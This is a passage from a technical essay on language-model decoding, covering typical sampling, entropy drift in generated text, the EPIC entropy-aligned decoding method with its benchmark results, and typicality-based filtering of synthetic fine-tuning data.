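Typical sampling restricts the choice of each token, but the typical set is a set of whole texts. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues prove a link between the two only for independent tokens with a fixed distribution. In that case, if every token's surprisal is within ε of the entropy, the average surprisal is too, so the text belongs to the typical set with the same tolerance.

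Even then, the tolerance can be too loose to be useful. For the biased coin described earlier, the surprisal of heads is closer to the entropy than the surprisal of tails is, so typical sampling with any threshold up to 0.7 chooses heads every time and produces the mode.

When tokens depend on one another, the link between typical tokens and typical texts can fail completely. Suppose a model starts with one of two equally likely openings. After the first, it always produces the same 100-token passage. After the second, it draws each of the next 100 tokens uniformly from ten options. Every token then has exactly the expected surprisal given the tokens before it, so every possible text is perfectly typical token by token. But the text with the fixed passage has a total surprisal of 0.7 nats and every other text has 231, so none is close to the entropy of the whole distribution, which is 116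 nats.

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* proves a more general result with a different target. For a long random sample from any language model with a lower limit on its token probabilities, the average surprisal approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions along that same text, even if the tokens are not independent. For example, if the surprisal at each position has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average surprisal of a 1,000-token sample has at most a 10% chance of differing from that average entropy by more than 0.2 nats.

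Ordinary sampling therefore already produces typical text in this sense, so it is unclear why anyone should steer toward it. Bad text can also be typical under the theorem, because surprisal and entropy are both low in a repetitive loop and can both be high in gibberish.

### Entropy drift

Ahmed and Singh answer that ordinary sampling draws from the model's typical set, which can differ from the typical set of human writing. A model is entropy-calibrated if the entropy of its own text equals the average surprisal it assigns to human text. A model can predict human text very well and still be miscalibrated in this sense, because small errors can accumulate as it generates text.

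They use a bound from Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. If the model's KL divergence from human text is at most ε nats per token, the gap over T tokens is at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (T log M + log(1/ε))

where M is the size of the vocabulary. With ε = 0.001, T = 500 and M = 50,000, this comes to about 5,420 nats. Completely random tokens would have an entropy of only 5,410, so the bound rules out nothing. That does not show that real models drift so far, only that accurate next-token prediction cannot guarantee that they won't.

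Braverman and colleagues measured substantial drift in GPT-2. Its perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long generations, equivalent to averages of 3.17 and 4.11 nats per token.

The problem persists in larger models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters by having them continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy of the models' own text rose as the text got longer, while the surprisal of human text stayed level or fell slightly. For prose, the calibration error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have an error only 11% smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the error.

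Their explanation is that a model may write a token it barely saw in training, which leaves it in an unfamiliar context where its next predictions are worse. More data makes familiar tokens safer but also introduces new rare ones. If the frequency of the rth most common item is proportional to 1/r^a, the chance of producing an item seen only once falls with the amount of data m as m^(1/a − 1). The exponent is near zero for prose, where a is about 1, and −0.33 for code, where a is about 1.5. Cao and colleagues caution that three datasets are too few to establish this relationship.

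Instruction tuning, by contrast, lowers entropy and lowers it too far in the largest models. A correction that suits a base model could therefore make an instruction-tuned one worse.

Locally typical sampling does not correct drift directly, because its target is the model's current entropy. If the text has become incoherent and the entropy has risen to 6 nats, the method keeps the tokens with surprisal closest to 6 nats. It can help earlier by excluding the rare tokens that start the incoherence, but top-p sampling does that too.

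### Entropy-aligned decoding

The method that Ahmed and Singh propose, EPIC, looks at what each candidate token would lead to. It gives the token a weight of

q(token) × exp(−α × H(token))

Here q is the model's next-token probability and H is the expected entropy of the next few tokens if the model chooses this one. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and the four tokens after it have a total expected entropy of 12 nats, while token B has probability 0.4 and the four tokens after it have a total of 8 nats. With α = 0.2, B's share rises from 40% to 60%.

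The method fits α to held-out text or to a larger model's output so that the average lookahead entropy matches the average on that text. It estimates H by sampling two to four short continuations and averaging the entropies along them.

Calculating the lookahead entropy H for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. EPIC adds random noise to each token's log-probability, chosen so that picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to drawing one at random. It then uses bounds on H to rule out tokens that could not have the highest total. Ahmed and Singh estimate that only about four tokens per position need a full calculation.

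This weight is closely related to the power distribution. When the exponent is 1 + a and a is small, the power distribution's extra factor for continuations is approximately exp(−a × the entropy of the continuation). Braverman and colleagues prove that a power distribution with its exponent fitted to human text removes the entropy mismatch without making the model fit human text worse. The exponent of 4 used in the reasoning experiments had no such justification.

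The table shows Ahmed and Singh's results. Win rates are against min-p with a fraction of 0.2 and a temperature of 1.5.

| Method | Stories, win rate | Summaries, win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 54% | 49% | 72.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 51% | 52% | 74.4% |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 43% | 49% | 74.4% |
| Greedy | not tested | not tested | 79.3% |
| EPIC | 58% | 56% | 85.4% |

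EPIC's stories were also more varied than those from typical sampling, as measured by word overlap between stories. The mathematics result looks less secure because it comes from a random subset of GSM8K that may have been small. Every score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 82, and if the subset was that size, EPIC answered only five more questions correctly than greedy decoding. The writing results are based on a language model's preferences, and no human ratings confirm them.

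The proof that entropy matches also assumes that the text before each token is human, so it doesn't cover the drift that arises when a model continues its own writing. Ahmed and Singh do report close calibration on generated text, but this is an experimental result. They also describe EPIC as discouraging both loops and gibberish, yet a single α shifts entropy in only one direction. A positive α favours low-entropy continuations, which include loops, and a negative α favours high-entropy ones.

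### Typicality as a filter for training data

A developer could generate fine-tuning texts with typical sampling, or sample normally and keep whole texts whose log-probability is near the negative of the entropy. None of these studies fine-tuned a model on texts chosen either way. The closest evidence for the whole-text filter is the earlier finding by Meister and colleagues that people gave higher ratings to texts within one standard deviation of the entropy.

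In principle, the filter avoids the main danger of selecting by probability. In the LessWrong example, a normal text has a surprisal of 36.8 nats, which is almost exactly the entropy, and the odd texts are 13.8 nats lower. Keeping only texts within 5 nats of the entropy removes every odd text, however many samples the developer draws. If the original model still does the scoring, the accepted range stays fixed, and the new model fits the filtered texts exactly, a second round changes nothing because every new sample already passes.

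The filter also changes the model's distribution only mildly. If surprisals follow a bell curve, keeping the samples within one standard deviation of the mean retains 68% of them, so no text's probability can rise by a factor of more than 1.5, compared with 50 for best-of-50.

Generating the data with typical sampling is riskier because it truncates the distribution again in every round. In the 61-token example with τ = 0.5, a model that learns the truncated distribution exactly has 50 equally likely tokens after one round, 25 after two, and only one after seven. The software's tie-breaking rule determines which token remains. Top-p would leave only the most likely token after two rounds. At τ = 0.95, typical sampling would leave this distribution unchanged.

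Cao and colleagues warn that truncation in general makes a model cover less of the variety in human text, and that this variety matters for synthetic training data. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), the paper that introduced min-p, mentions a project that chose min-p at temperature 1.5 because it produced diverse training data while staying more accurate than other methods.

The whole-text filter can reject a correct reply because of its length. If replies average 0.2 nats per token and the entropy is 30 nats, the band centres on replies of about 150 tokens. A correct solution of 100 tokens would have a surprisal of about 20 nats, and a 5-nat band would reject it. Dividing surprisal by length would avoid this, but it could let through short replies that skip the working.

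An answer with ordinary information content can also be wrong. Suppose half of a model's solutions are right, with an average surprisal of 18 nats, and half are wrong, with an average of 22, and both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 4. Any band centred on the overall average of 20 nats keeps equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so accuracy stays at 50%. Keeping the more probable half of the samples would raise it to 69%. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found reasoning tasks where the most probable of 50 replies was more accurate than a random one. A typicality filter would discard many of those most probable replies.

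The filter therefore seems more promising for stories and other open-ended writing, where developers have no answer key and highly probable text is often repetitive. A direct test would fine-tune three copies of one model on the same number of samples each: one copy on random samples, one on high-probability samples, and one on samples whose information content is close to the model's entropy. People would then rate each copy's outputs, and the test would also measure how much variety each copy retains.
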